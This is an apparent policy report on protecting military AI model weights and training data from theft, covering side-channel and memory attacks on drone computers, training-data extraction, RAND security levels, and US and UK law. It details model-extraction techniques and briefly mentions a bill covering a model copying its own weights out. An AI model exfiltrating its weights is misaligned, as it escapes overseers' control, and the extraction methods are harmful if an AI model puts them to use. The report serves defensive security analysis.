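They tried it on a classifier for five types of military vehicle: tanks, self-propelled artillery, air-defence vehicles and two families of armoured troop carrier. It scored 40.94%. In a second run, they trained the attacker's tools on the training data itself, as a worst case, and the score rose to 46.04%. Both scores are in the low band.

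The average overstates how much the attack recovered. Quality loss was 100% in the first run, but the researchers explain that this figure is inflated because the reconstruction process keeps pictures the target already classifies correctly. The other three figures were 14.64%, 25.84% and 23.28%. Random guessing among five classes would be right about 20% of the time, so the attacker learned almost nothing.

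The low scores offer limited reassurance because the classifier was poor. It recognised only about 70% of test pictures, and the researchers think this partly explains the scores. On a collection of everyday pictures, where the models were more accurate, the scores ranged from about 56% to 69%, depending on the design of the network. An armed force would field an accurate model, and accurate models may leak more. Even the names of the classes could be useful to an enemy, who could learn from them which vehicles the force has trained its drones to find.

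### Memorised text and training on classified data

Language models can leak training data more directly, by repeating sentences from it. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to each token in a document, given the tokens before it. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each token in a 20-token sentence it wasn't trained on, the chance that it produces the whole sentence is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. If repeated training has raised each probability to 0.99, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so anyone who types the opening words will probably get the rest.

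In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and got it to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. Commercial models learn largely from public web pages, so such a leak mainly threatens privacy and copyright. A leak of passages from secret reports would be far more serious.

The Pentagon plans to train models on such reports. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites a March 2026 MIT Technology Review article, AI companies would train military versions of their models in accredited data centres. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The department would first test the benefits on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Until now, generative models on classified networks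 have read classified documents to answer questions but have not been trained on them.

When a chatbot looks up a secret document, the document stays in a database, where administrators can delete it or restrict it to users with the right clearance. If the model has trained on the document, some of its content is spread through billions of weights. No one can attach a clearance to individual weights, and reliably removing the document may require retraining the model without it.

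The department would therefore have to classify the whole file at the level of the most secret item in its training data. The same applies to every backup, lower-precision version and model distilled from it, because distillation can transfer secrets as well as skills. The developer could not move the improved weights back to its commercial servers. A thief who got the file would have a working model and could recover part of the intelligence archive it was trained on by running enough queries in private.

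A single model trained on everybody's secrets would also expose them all to every user, as the early NGC2 prototype did, and better access controls could not fix the model. The department could train separate versions for separate groups, which costs more and gives each model less to learn from, or keep the most sensitive reports in a database and out of training. To find out how much this matters, testers could plant invented secrets in the training data for the unclassified tests and count how many an ordinary user can get the model to repeat.

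## Models recovered from captured drones and devices

On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the United States had been flying from Afghanistan. State television soon showed the aircraft, which looked almost undamaged. Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had brought it down, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

Public evidence supports only part of Iran's claim to have learned nearly everything about the RQ-170 drone. In 2013 Iran broadcast aerial video that it said came from the drone's memory. In 2014 it displayed a copy of the aircraft, and in February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that Israel said was based on the RQ-170. Iran could reproduce the shape and, if the video was genuine, read some of the stored recordings. Nothing public shows that it reproduced the sensors or the stealth coating.

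The RQ-170 predates neural-network detectors like the one in Project Maven, so Iran almost certainly got no model from it. A drone that carries the truck detector would give its captor more, because the drone has to work through jamming and so needs the weights on board. If engineers encrypt the weights, the drone also has to carry the means to decrypt them, because nobody can send it a key through the jamming.

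### AI computers in drones recovered in Ukraine

Investigators in Ukraine have found commercial AI computers in Russian drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published a list of parts from the V2U, an attack drone that the service said could search for and choose targets by itself. Its computer was a Jetson Orin module, which the American company Nvidia sells for robots and cameras, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. The same year, Ukrainian officers reported a Jetson Orin in a version of the larger Shahed attack drone.

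These findings show that Russia puts AI hardware in drones it expects to lose. They are mainly useful for tracing suppliers and do not show how well the software works. There is no well-known public case of either side recovering a working model from the other's drones. Shumaker and colleagues warn that an enemy could capture a deployed military model along with its weights, but they do not describe a case. As with thefts from AI laboratories, the absence of a well-known case is weak evidence that no such recovery has happened.

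### Storage, memory and side channels

A model is easiest to find in the drone's permanent storage, usually a memory card or flash chip, which keeps its contents without power. If the file is not encrypted, the captor can copy it exactly, even if the rest of the drone no longer works.

Encryption protects the model file only until the drone uses it. The processor has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so they are normally unprotected in working memory while the detector runs. Some devices also send them along a cable or circuit to a separate AI chip. In a master's thesis at the University of Lübeck, Treff recovered a model perfectly by monitoring the USB connection between a small computer and Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, an AI accelerator. Smith and Ingram describe a similar attack that recovered entire models from unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics chip.

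Working memory keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off, and for longer when it is cold. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) used this effect on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, that was supplying a model to the same Intel accelerator. The attack recovered the model's complete design, and its weights with an error rate of 0.04%. The copy was at most 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the original. *Ice Ice Baby*, a 2023 talk at the security conference REcon, presented a rig for reading the memory of modern embedded devices that cost less than $1,000 to build. But the method requires a device that is still running or has only just stopped, and a drone's battery may have been dead for hours before the drone is found.

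If both storage and memory are out of reach, the chip may still give the weights away through a side channel, meaning unintended leakage such as power use or radio emission. A neural network adds up its weighted inputs one step at a time:

*sⱼ* = *sⱼ*₋₁ + *wⱼxⱼ*

Here *xⱼ* is an input, *wⱼ* is the secret weight and *sⱼ* is the running total. When the chip replaces one total with the next, some bits change, such as the last two when 0110 becomes 0101. More changes usually produce a slightly stronger signal. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total can work out how many bits would change for each possible weight. Over many inputs, the predictions for the correct weight should match the recorded signal best.

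### What laboratories have extracted

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method on two Nvidia Jetson boards, one of them from the Orin family that investigators found in the V2U. They removed each board's heat sink, placed a small electromagnetic probe near the chip and recorded the signal with a laboratory oscilloscope. Their target was EfficientNet, a widely used image-recognition network.

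| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked successfully | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

This was a small part of EfficientNet, which has millions of parameters. The Orin was harder to attack in one respect, because its chip adds four products in a single step. In deeper layers, an attacker therefore has to guess four 8-bit weights together, which means 2³² combinations (about 4 billion) instead of 256.

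Horvath and colleagues thought a full extraction was beyond their own computing power but within reach of a state. At six minutes per weight, extracting the truck detector's 25 million weights would take one graphics card about 285 years, or 1,000 cards about three and a half months. This estimate assumes that every layer is as easy to attack as the first two, but later work by some of the same researchers suggests that some are harder.

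In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) say they know of no side-channel attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. They give two main reasons. A trained network discards detail as it processes a picture, so the inputs to its deeper layers vary less and an attacker can learn less about the weights from them. Rounding also means that several candidate weights can produce the same result, because adding a tiny number to a large total may leave the total unchanged.

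In simulated attacks where the attacker received a perfect signal, 5,000 recordings were enough to copy a small eight-layer network. The copy was as accurate as the original, though not identical to it. An 11-layer network took 20,000 recordings. For ResNet-18, a common network with 21 layers and 11 million weights, the attack failed even with 200,000 recordings, and the computing cost more than $5,000.

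The team then added as much noise as it estimated the BarraCUDA measurements had contained. The BarraCUDA study had used a network with random weights. With a trained network and 12.24 million recordings, the simulated attack exactly recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second. Errors in the first layer carried over into the second, whereas the team's simulation of the BarraCUDA setting had corrected them as it went.

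A partial copy of a model can still help an attacker. In the simulations without noise, attackers who had recovered the early layers needed less training data to rebuild the rest. Their altered pictures also fooled the original model more often than pictures made using a model trained from scratch. This may be enough for an enemy designing camouflage. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer weights, which many edge devices use and which may be easier to recover.

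A much-quoted figure of 99.91% accuracy comes from *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), an attack that aimed instead to identify a model's settings, such as the type and size of each layer. *TPUXtract* measured radio emissions from a Google Edge TPU, a small AI chip, on one of Google's Coral boards. It compared the signal from each layer of the unknown model with signals from test layers run on the same board. Each layer had up to 5,530 possibilities and took about three hours. The 99.91% is the average share of settings identified correctly across 18 models.

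NC State, the researchers' university, misleadingly announced that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". The attack recovers the model's settings but not its weights, and without the weights the copy cannot recognise a truck. If the owner started from a published design, as many teams do, the settings are already public. They would be more useful for an unpublished design, because an attacker must already know the design to use BarraCUDA.

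Attacks on the weights have continued to improve. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that large networks mostly use. They made the attack more efficient by combining signals from many calculations that shared the same weight, but the target network had only two layers. In an exploratory test, they also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card running a language model, from 100 centimetres away and through glass, but they did not steal the model.

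A thief may not need to steal all of a model's weights. Some developers adapt a public model by training only a small set of additional weights, and a thief who downloads the public model then needs to steal only that set. A military detector built this way would be easier to steal than its size suggests.

Other recent work has narrower aims. *Guess My Weight* (2026) tries to recover the exact value of one 32-bit weight, the first in the first layer. *Leaking at the Edge* reconstructs the images that an Edge TPU is processing. Reconstructing them would be of little use to someone who has captured a drone, since they can choose its input, but it could matter for a camera still in service.

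### From a laboratory bench to a wrecked drone

The BarraCUDA team had a working board, an identical one to practise on, knowledge of the model's design and control over millions of inputs. A captor may have only a damaged board. Commercial parts partly offset this disadvantage, because the captor can buy the same Jetson to study and may be able to move an intact storage chip to a new board. Most of the remaining difficulty is in the side-channel attack, which requires the original processor to run the original model for days.

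Recovering an unencrypted model file from a captured device is little harder than recovering one in a laboratory. The captor needs an intact storage chip and someone who can read it, and doesn't need an oscilloscope to measure the device's electrical signals.

The enemy also needs to extract the model from only one captured drone. If, for example, each lost drone had an independent 2% chance of yielding the model, the enemy would have an 18% chance of getting it after ten losses and a 98% chance after 200. A protection that works on most drones may therefore not protect a model that thousands of drones carry.

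### Defences and where each breaks

The usual first defense is to encrypt the storage and keep the key inside the processor, which releases the key only to software with a valid signature. Someone who removes the storage chip then cannot read its contents, and a crash that destroys the processor also destroys the key.

An encrypted model is hard to protect on a drone that has to start without help. If the drone unlocks the model whenever someone switches it on, it also does so for a captor, and the decrypted weights are then in working memory. The owner can instead load the key before take-off and keep it only in memory that loses its contents without power. That protects a drone whose battery has died, but not one that lands intact with its computer running. A brief power failure in flight could also leave the drone without its detection model.

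The processor can also have flaws. In 2018 security researchers disclosed one in the start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch games console and an early Jetson board. It let anyone holding the device run their own software on it, and Nvidia could not repair chips it had already sold because the code cannot be changed after manufacture.

A side-channel attack on the key may also be easier than one on the model. With a perfect signal, Qaiss and colleagues needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a key for AES, the standard cipher, but more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple network. A stolen key would decrypt every weight exactly. Makers of security chips have worked since the 1990s to protect keys from such attacks, but a cheap drone computer may lack their best protections.

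Anti-tamper design makes captured equipment harder to take apart and understand. Engineers can seal a circuit board in resin, add sensors that detect someone opening the case, or shield the chip to weaken its emissions. They can also change the order of calculations at random or mix random numbers into them, so that the signal no longer matches an attacker's predictions. Horvath and colleagues note that this slows the model down, which is a problem for a drone tracking a moving vehicle. Nvidia responded to their findings by advising users to prevent physical access, but the owner of a lost drone cannot do that.

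US policy treats anti-tamper protection as a way to gain time. Pentagon Directive 5200.47E, issued in 2015, covers weapons for American forces and for export. It requires programmes to protect their most critical technology so that an enemy who captures it cannot quickly copy it or develop countermeasures. Each programme must first decide what is critical. In 2004 the GAO examined an earlier version of the policy and found that this decision was subjective and that protection could be costly and difficult to add. The decision is even harder for a file of weights, because the same detector network may need no protection if it was trained on public pictures but a great deal if it was trained on secret ones.

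A drone can also erase its model when it is lost. If the storage is encrypted, it only has to delete the key, which takes a fraction of a second. Recognising the loss is harder. A drone built to work through jamming cannot treat a broken radio link as a sign of capture, because the enemy could then make it erase its model by jamming it. A sudden impact is a better sign, but it may cut the power before the erasure finishes, and a drone that glides to a soft landing may not register an impact. An attack drone normally destroys its computer when it explodes, so the ones that fail to explode are the most useful to an enemy.

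The last option is to put less on the drone. A detector for one mission does not need to recognise every vehicle the force knows about, and it can output numbers instead of names, with the list of names kept at headquarters. Engineers can also leave secret pictures out of the training data. However, a smaller network does not necessarily leak less. When Shumaker and colleagues reconstructed training pictures from three common designs, the largest, VGG16, revealed the most, but the smallest, MobileNetV2, revealed more than the medium-sized ResNet50. An enemy can also test camouflage against a captured model even if its training data contained no secrets.

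### Protecting a drone that is meant to be lost

For an expendable drone, the owner has to compare the cost of protection with the harm it prevents before the model goes out of date. Let *T* be the number of weeks until the owner replaces the model, *E* the number of weeks an enemy needs to extract it and put it to use, and *V* the harm that the copy then does each week. If the enemy captures a drone at the start, the harm is

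*V* × (*T* − *E*)

or nothing if *E* is longer than *T*. Suppose the force has 10,000 drones at $1,000 each, replaces the model every six weeks and faces an enemy who needs two weeks. The copy is then useful for four weeks. Anti-tamper parts that cost $200 per drone and delay the enemy by another four weeks would remove the harm entirely, for $2 million. This is worthwhile only if the copy would do more than $500,000 of harm a week. The same money would buy 2,000 more drones.

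Replacing the model every four weeks would cut the useful period to two weeks without any new parts. The owner trains and tests each new version only once for the whole fleet, but someone has to install it on every drone. Camouflage that fools the old version may also fool the new one, so the formula understates the harm unless the two versions differ enough to prevent this.

For large surveillance drones, by contrast, protection can save more than it costs. Protecting 20 aircraft at $500,000 each costs $10 million. If their model stays in service for five years and a copy does the same $500,000 of harm a week, delaying the copy by a year prevents $26 million of harm.

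These prices are invented, but the comparison suggests that a cheap drone should have the protections that cost almost nothing per aircraft, such as the storage encryption its computer already supports, and few of the expensive ones. It should not carry the same model as the surveillance aircraft, because the enemy could recover that model from a crashed drone. A force can train a separate, narrower model for its expendable drones, using pictures it can accept losing.

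## Protecting models against theft

A large language model running in a data centre is easier to protect than a truck-detection model on a drone flying over enemy forces. When a drone crashes, its owner loses control of the hardware that holds the model. The owner of a data centre can restrict physical access to the hardware, let people use the model without giving them the file, and add guards, logs and special equipment.

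### RAND's five security levels

RAND describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each designed to stop the attackers in the class with the same number. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a second proof of identity, a record of who opened the file |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, managed keys, searches for stray copies, tests by outsiders |
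| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret data |

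A company can get much of SL1 by buying modern computers and using a standard cloud provider. SL2 takes more discipline. For example, the company must install security updates on production servers within 21 days and make sure that nobody can edit the access logs. At SL3, the company assumes that the attacker already works there or knows of a flaw that the company doesn't. At SL4, it stops trusting ordinary software at critical points, so it has to use a physical device to enforce the most important rules.

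RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker gets through each layer with probability *f*, the chance of getting through *n* independent layers is *fⁿ*. With *f* at 30%, that is 9% for two layers, 0.8% for four and 0.007% for eight. But real layers often share a weakness. If one attacker in 100 has an administrator's account that opens every layer, the overall chance is still about 1% with eight layers.

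RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, because some necessary equipment did not exist, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

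Few outsiders have tried to place the leading laboratories on this scale. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought the most advanced might have begun on SL4 and that some laboratories were far behind. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people working on SL5, so she knows the field, but her estimate was an informal impression given in a talk and is now a year and a half old. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) say more vaguely that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the basic practices.

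If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, a foreign intelligence service could probably steal a commercial model from most companies that make one.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The first step is to find every copy of a model's weights, because a company can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at some laboratories still kept weights on their own computers, including laptops, a practice that SL2 forbids. A network scan can look for known weight files, but it may miss one that somebody has split up or stored at lower precision.

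The next step is to reduce the number of people who can open the file. If each of *m* people has a probability *q* of stealing the model or losing control of their account in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If *q* is 0.1%, the risk is 63% for 1,000 people and 3% for 30. These figures are illustrative, but they show why some of RAND's experts insisted on a limit in the low tens. Others thought such a low limit was unnecessary or impossible, since many researchers need to work with the model.

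RAND answers that objection by proposing to give researchers a restricted program instead of the model's weights. A researcher submits an experiment, the program runs it on the weights, and the researcher receives only the results. The program should be short and simple so that reviewers can check all of it. But some research requires direct access to the weights, and every exception weakens the protection. The program also can't stop someone from using the model's answers to copy its behaviour.

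Requiring two people to approve access protects against a single corrupt employee. One person asks to open the weights, a second checks the reason, and the system grants access only when both have signed with their own hardware keys. Among the 30 people in the example, the chance that at least two become corrupt in the same year is about 0.04%, roughly 70 times lower than the chance that one does.

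That calculation assumes that the second person checks each request. If colleagues approve half of all requests without reading them, a corrupt employee succeeds half the time on the first attempt. An intruder may also take over two accounts, or the account of the administrator who decides whose approval counts. At ten minutes each, checking 500 requests a week would take 83 hours, about the work of two full-time employees.

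### Encryption and keys

Encrypting the weights protects them from someone who steals a disk, provided that the key is somewhere else. Large organisations often keep keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that performs encryption without revealing its most important key. The process has four steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a file key.
2. The module encrypts the file key with a master key that never leaves the module.
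3. When a server needs the model, it proves its identity to the module, which decrypts the file key and sends it back.
4. The server uses the file key to decrypt the weights into its memory.

An intruder who controls the server can make the same request, and the module cannot detect that the server is compromised. The weights are also unprotected in memory while the model is running. RAND recommends developing similar modules designed for machine learning, which might keep the weights inside the device even while people use the model.

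At SL5, RAND asks for a policy under which nobody can recover a lost key by another route. This removes a way in for spies, but an armed force that lost its only key during a war would also lose the model.

### Confidential computing and the attacks of 2025

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the server is using them. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and keeps one area closed even to the server's administrator. In a step called attestation, the processor sends the owner's key server a signed report of the software running in that area. The key server checks the signature and releases the key to the weights file only if the software is the approved version.

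Nvidia has offered a form of confidential computing on its data-centre chips since the H100. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw the technology as the next big step in protecting weights, although RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024. The loss of speed seems small. In 2024 tests on an H100, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that typical language-model queries ran less than 7% slower.

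In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on this technology, each using a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Got around Intel's and AMD's memory protection |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 or less | Extracted the key that signs Intel's attestation reports |
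| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | Under $1,000 | Extracted signing keys from newer systems and undermined Nvidia's protection |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the fact that the processor, for speed, always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. The researchers could not read the encrypted data directly, but they could see when a value repeated, and they worked out the signing key from the patterns.

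A stolen signing key is more dangerous than a glimpse of one server's memory. An attacker can use the key to sign a false report that an unprotected computer is protected. Because the signature is valid, the owner's key server releases the file key, which gives the attacker the model. This works until the chip maker cancels the stolen key or the owner stops trusting it.

Intel and AMD responded that they do not promise their products will stop someone with physical access to the memory. That limit is reasonable for a company that runs its own guarded data centre, where an attacker would need an insider to install the board. RAND's SL3 already includes regular sweeps for unauthorised devices, which might find the board.

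These attacks are a bigger problem when a developer installs its model on somebody else's computers. Confidential computing was supposed to let the developer do this without trusting the customer's staff. Because of the attacks, a developer that sends weights to a military data centre still has to rely on the military's guards and personnel checks. A defence ministry that rents servers from a cloud company likewise has to rely on that company's technicians.

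The technology still helps against the far larger number of intruders who never enter the building. But attestation proves only which software is running, and approved software can have flaws. An attacker might use a flaw like the one Wiz found in Nvidia's server software in 2025 to get weights out through the approved program.

### Isolated networks

An air gap prevents attacks that need an outside connection. At security level 5 (SL5), RAND recommends keeping every copy of the model that is not in production use on a completely isolated network, under rules that stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

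Users have to be able to reach a model, though, and a commercial model's users are on the internet. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a company could serve a model at all under SL5. Serving a model on a classified network is easier because the users already work inside the network and have clearances.

Isolation is incomplete even there, because somebody has to bring in new software and data. In 2008 an infected flash drive, plugged into a laptop at an American base in the Middle East, spread a program called agent.btz to classified and unclassified military networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The program still needed a way to get stolen data out, which would be much harder for a one-terabyte model than for a few documents.

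An isolated network is also harder to repair. RAND's SL5 puts security ahead of keeping the system running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to it even to fix a critical fault. A laboratory could probably tolerate an outage of a few days, but a headquarters planning an attack might not.

### Limits on outgoing data

With a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. If nobody is watching the connection, the limit only delays the theft. If the defenders have a probability *d* of noticing and stopping the transfer each day, the chance that the thief finishes is (1 − *d*)^*t*, where *t* is the length of the transfer in days.

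| Chance of discovery each day | Thief copies 1 TB (9.3 days) | Thief first halves the file (4.6 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 38% | 61% |
| 30% | 4% | 19% |

The last column applies to a thief who halves the weights' precision before sending them, which often reduces the model's accuracy only slightly. Good monitoring therefore matters more than the exact limit.

The lowest workable limit depends on how much data the model has to send out for legitimate reasons. A user who receives 50 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each, needs 1.6 kilobits per second, so 10 megabits per second is enough for 6,250 people reading answers at once, which would suit most headquarters. A commercial service with a million people reading at once needs 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would copy the terabyte in 83 minutes.

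This may be one reason RAND's experts argued so fiercely about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others said they would not work and would badly hurt legitimate use. Given these numbers, each side could be right about a different kind of service.

The limit has to apply to all the exits combined, because a thief who could use ten connections, each with its own limit, would need only a tenth of the time. It should also be built into hardware, as RAND calls for at SL4, since an intruder with administrator rights could raise a limit set in software. The limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, and it barely delays the theft of a file as small as the truck detector.

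### What Anthropic says it has deployed

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, one of the more specific published accounts of a laboratory's defences, describes more than 100 security controls covering an attack from the first break-in to the theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic now requires two people to approve access to the weights. Staff computers run only programs on an approved list (binary allowlisting), and changes to the company's systems follow stricter procedures. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It called these limits "preliminary" and gave no figure for them, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

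The ASL-3 controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's fuller report on the safeguards also says they are meant to protect weights from "non-state threat actors". The company's policy at the time also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the standard. ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, and neither level covers a determined intelligence service.

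Anthropic predicted that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect" and said it would keep improving it. The candour is welcome, but this is a company's account of its own security, and it describes which controls exist without reporting how often they fail.

### After a theft

The owner of a model can't delete a stolen copy of its weights, but a fingerprint helps to show where a suspicious model came from. One method is to train the model to give odd, secret answers to a few secret prompts. If somebody else's model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy.

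Secret prompts can provide strong evidence that a model is a stolen copy. If an owner has ten such prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to each, the chance that it gets five or more right is about one in 40 million. In 2024 Jiashu Xu and colleagues tested this kind of fingerprint on 11 language models and found that it survived further training. A thief who knows the method may still be able to remove the fingerprint or block answers that look odd.

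A developer can also give each customer a version with a different fingerprint. If the weights appear online, as Llama's did, the fingerprint shows whose copy leaked. Such a fingerprint is technically a backdoor, so an armed force that tests its models for backdoors should know that the developer has added one, and would have to be sure it does nothing else.

Fingerprints work less well against spies, who would keep a stolen language model on their own network, where the owner can't send it prompts. Drones are a partial exception, because an army that recovers an enemy drone with a readable model on board can compare the model's weights with those of its own models. This comparison can reveal theft because separately trained networks have very different weights, while a stolen network still resembles the original after a little further training.

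After confirming a theft, the owner should work out what the thief can now do and replace the model where that would help. Engineers can retrain the truck detector on new pictures, preferably with a different design, so that camouflage that fools the old version is less likely to fool the new one. Replacing a large language model costs much more. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

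Replacing a stolen model doesn't undo all the harm. The thief keeps the old model's abilities, and any secrets in its training data stay exposed. If the model was trained on reports of where a unit keeps its ammunition, the unit has to move the ammunition.

### What American law requires

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two main provisions on the security of military AI. Both place duties on the Pentagon, and one should eventually bind its suppliers.

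The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a policy on AI security. The policy must cover malicious model files, tampering, prompt injection and model extraction, among other threats. The section also required the department to review its practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August. The report must list gaps in the department's defences and assess the risk from AI software that staff use without permission.

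U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which explicitly mentions model weights, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers theft, insiders, poisoned data and tampering. The Pentagon must then change its procurement rules so that companies that develop, store or host its AI have to follow the framework. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's own networks for secret and military work.

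Section 1513 is the closest thing in American law to a requirement to protect military model weights from a foreign state. But it sets no deadline for the framework or the new procurement rules. Its only fixed date is for a status update to Congress, also due on 16 June. It does not oblige a supplier to do anything until the Pentagon changes its rules or writes the requirements into a contract.

The policy, the August report and the framework do not appear to be public. The law requires the department to send its reports to committees, not to publish them, so the department may have met the deadlines without outsiders being able to confirm it.

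Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the Pentagon will give security much weight. They cite a January 2026 memo by its head, Pete Hegseth, which contains the phrase "speed wins". Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefit. Since the Pentagon has declared speed the priority, it can use that clause to justify light requirements.

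### Older contract rules

Suppliers already have some binding duties. Since 2017, Pentagon contracts have required companies that handle its sensitive unclassified information to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements, and to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. RAND includes the same list among the many measures in SL3.

These rules protect the Pentagon's information, which may not include a model's weights. The weights of a truck detector trained on the military's own drone video probably qualify, but those of a chatbot that a company built with its own money and sells to everyone probably do not, at least until the Pentagon trains it further on government data.

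For years most companies assessed themselves, and some of their scores were badly wrong. The contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant later put its score at −142. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. The case doesn't show how common such errors are, but it is a good reason not to rely on a supplier's own assessment.

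The Pentagon began to phase in a stricter certification programme in November 2025. Under its schedule, outside assessors were to check many more companies from November 2026. Section 1513 requires the department to build its AI framework on this programme, so an assessor might one day check how a supplier stores model weights.

Every system in the department also needs formal permission to operate, which an official grants after examining its security. Chiulli wrote his memo on NGC2 as part of this process. A 2025 guide from the Pentagon's chief information officer explains how to apply the process to AI.

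### Advice from the NSA, and Britain's rules

In April 2024, the NSA's AI Security Center and partner agencies from five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which recommends keeping weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network or in a hardware security module. Companies are not legally required to follow this advice. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 of the 2026 act requires the centre to write further guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

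Britain also has a mixture of binding and voluntary rules. Ministry of Defence staff must follow JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the ministry issued in November 2024. Suppliers must meet the ministry's cybersecurity standard when their contracts include it. The government's code of practice for the security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out 13 principles and is voluntary.

| Measure | Who has to follow it | Public evidence of compliance |
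|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | The Pentagon | None apparent |
| Section 1513 | The Pentagon now, suppliers once it changes its rules | None apparent |
| NIST 800-171, through contracts | Suppliers with sensitive Pentagon information | Self-assessments, some of them wrong, and a growing number of outside checks |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Nobody | Not applicable |
| JSP 936 | Britain's Ministry of Defence | Little that outsiders can check |
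| British AI security code | Nobody | Not applicable |

### The unfinished act for 2027

Congress has not yet passed a successor to the 2026 act. The House approved its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill would set up a programme to record, analyse and fix incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. An earlier text from the House Armed Services Committee paired that programme with a framework for rapidly deploying new AI models.

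MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported that the Senate committee's version would make all the services use the same process to approve a system's security. That could spare suppliers from proving the same thing several times. But Senate Democrats blocked debate in July, partly over military action against Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the act's future as uncertain on 17 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers in the elections. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act together with the defence budget.

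A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), deals with theft more directly. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in June. Its list of "covered incidents" begins with the theft of model weights and includes credible evidence of attempted theft. It also covers attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of the system. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee and is not law.

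### What protection costs

Basic security is fairly cheap. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment under its certification programme would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years, excluding the security measures themselves. A large AI laboratory could easily afford this, but a ten-person firm that makes a detector for drones might decide not to bid for a contract.

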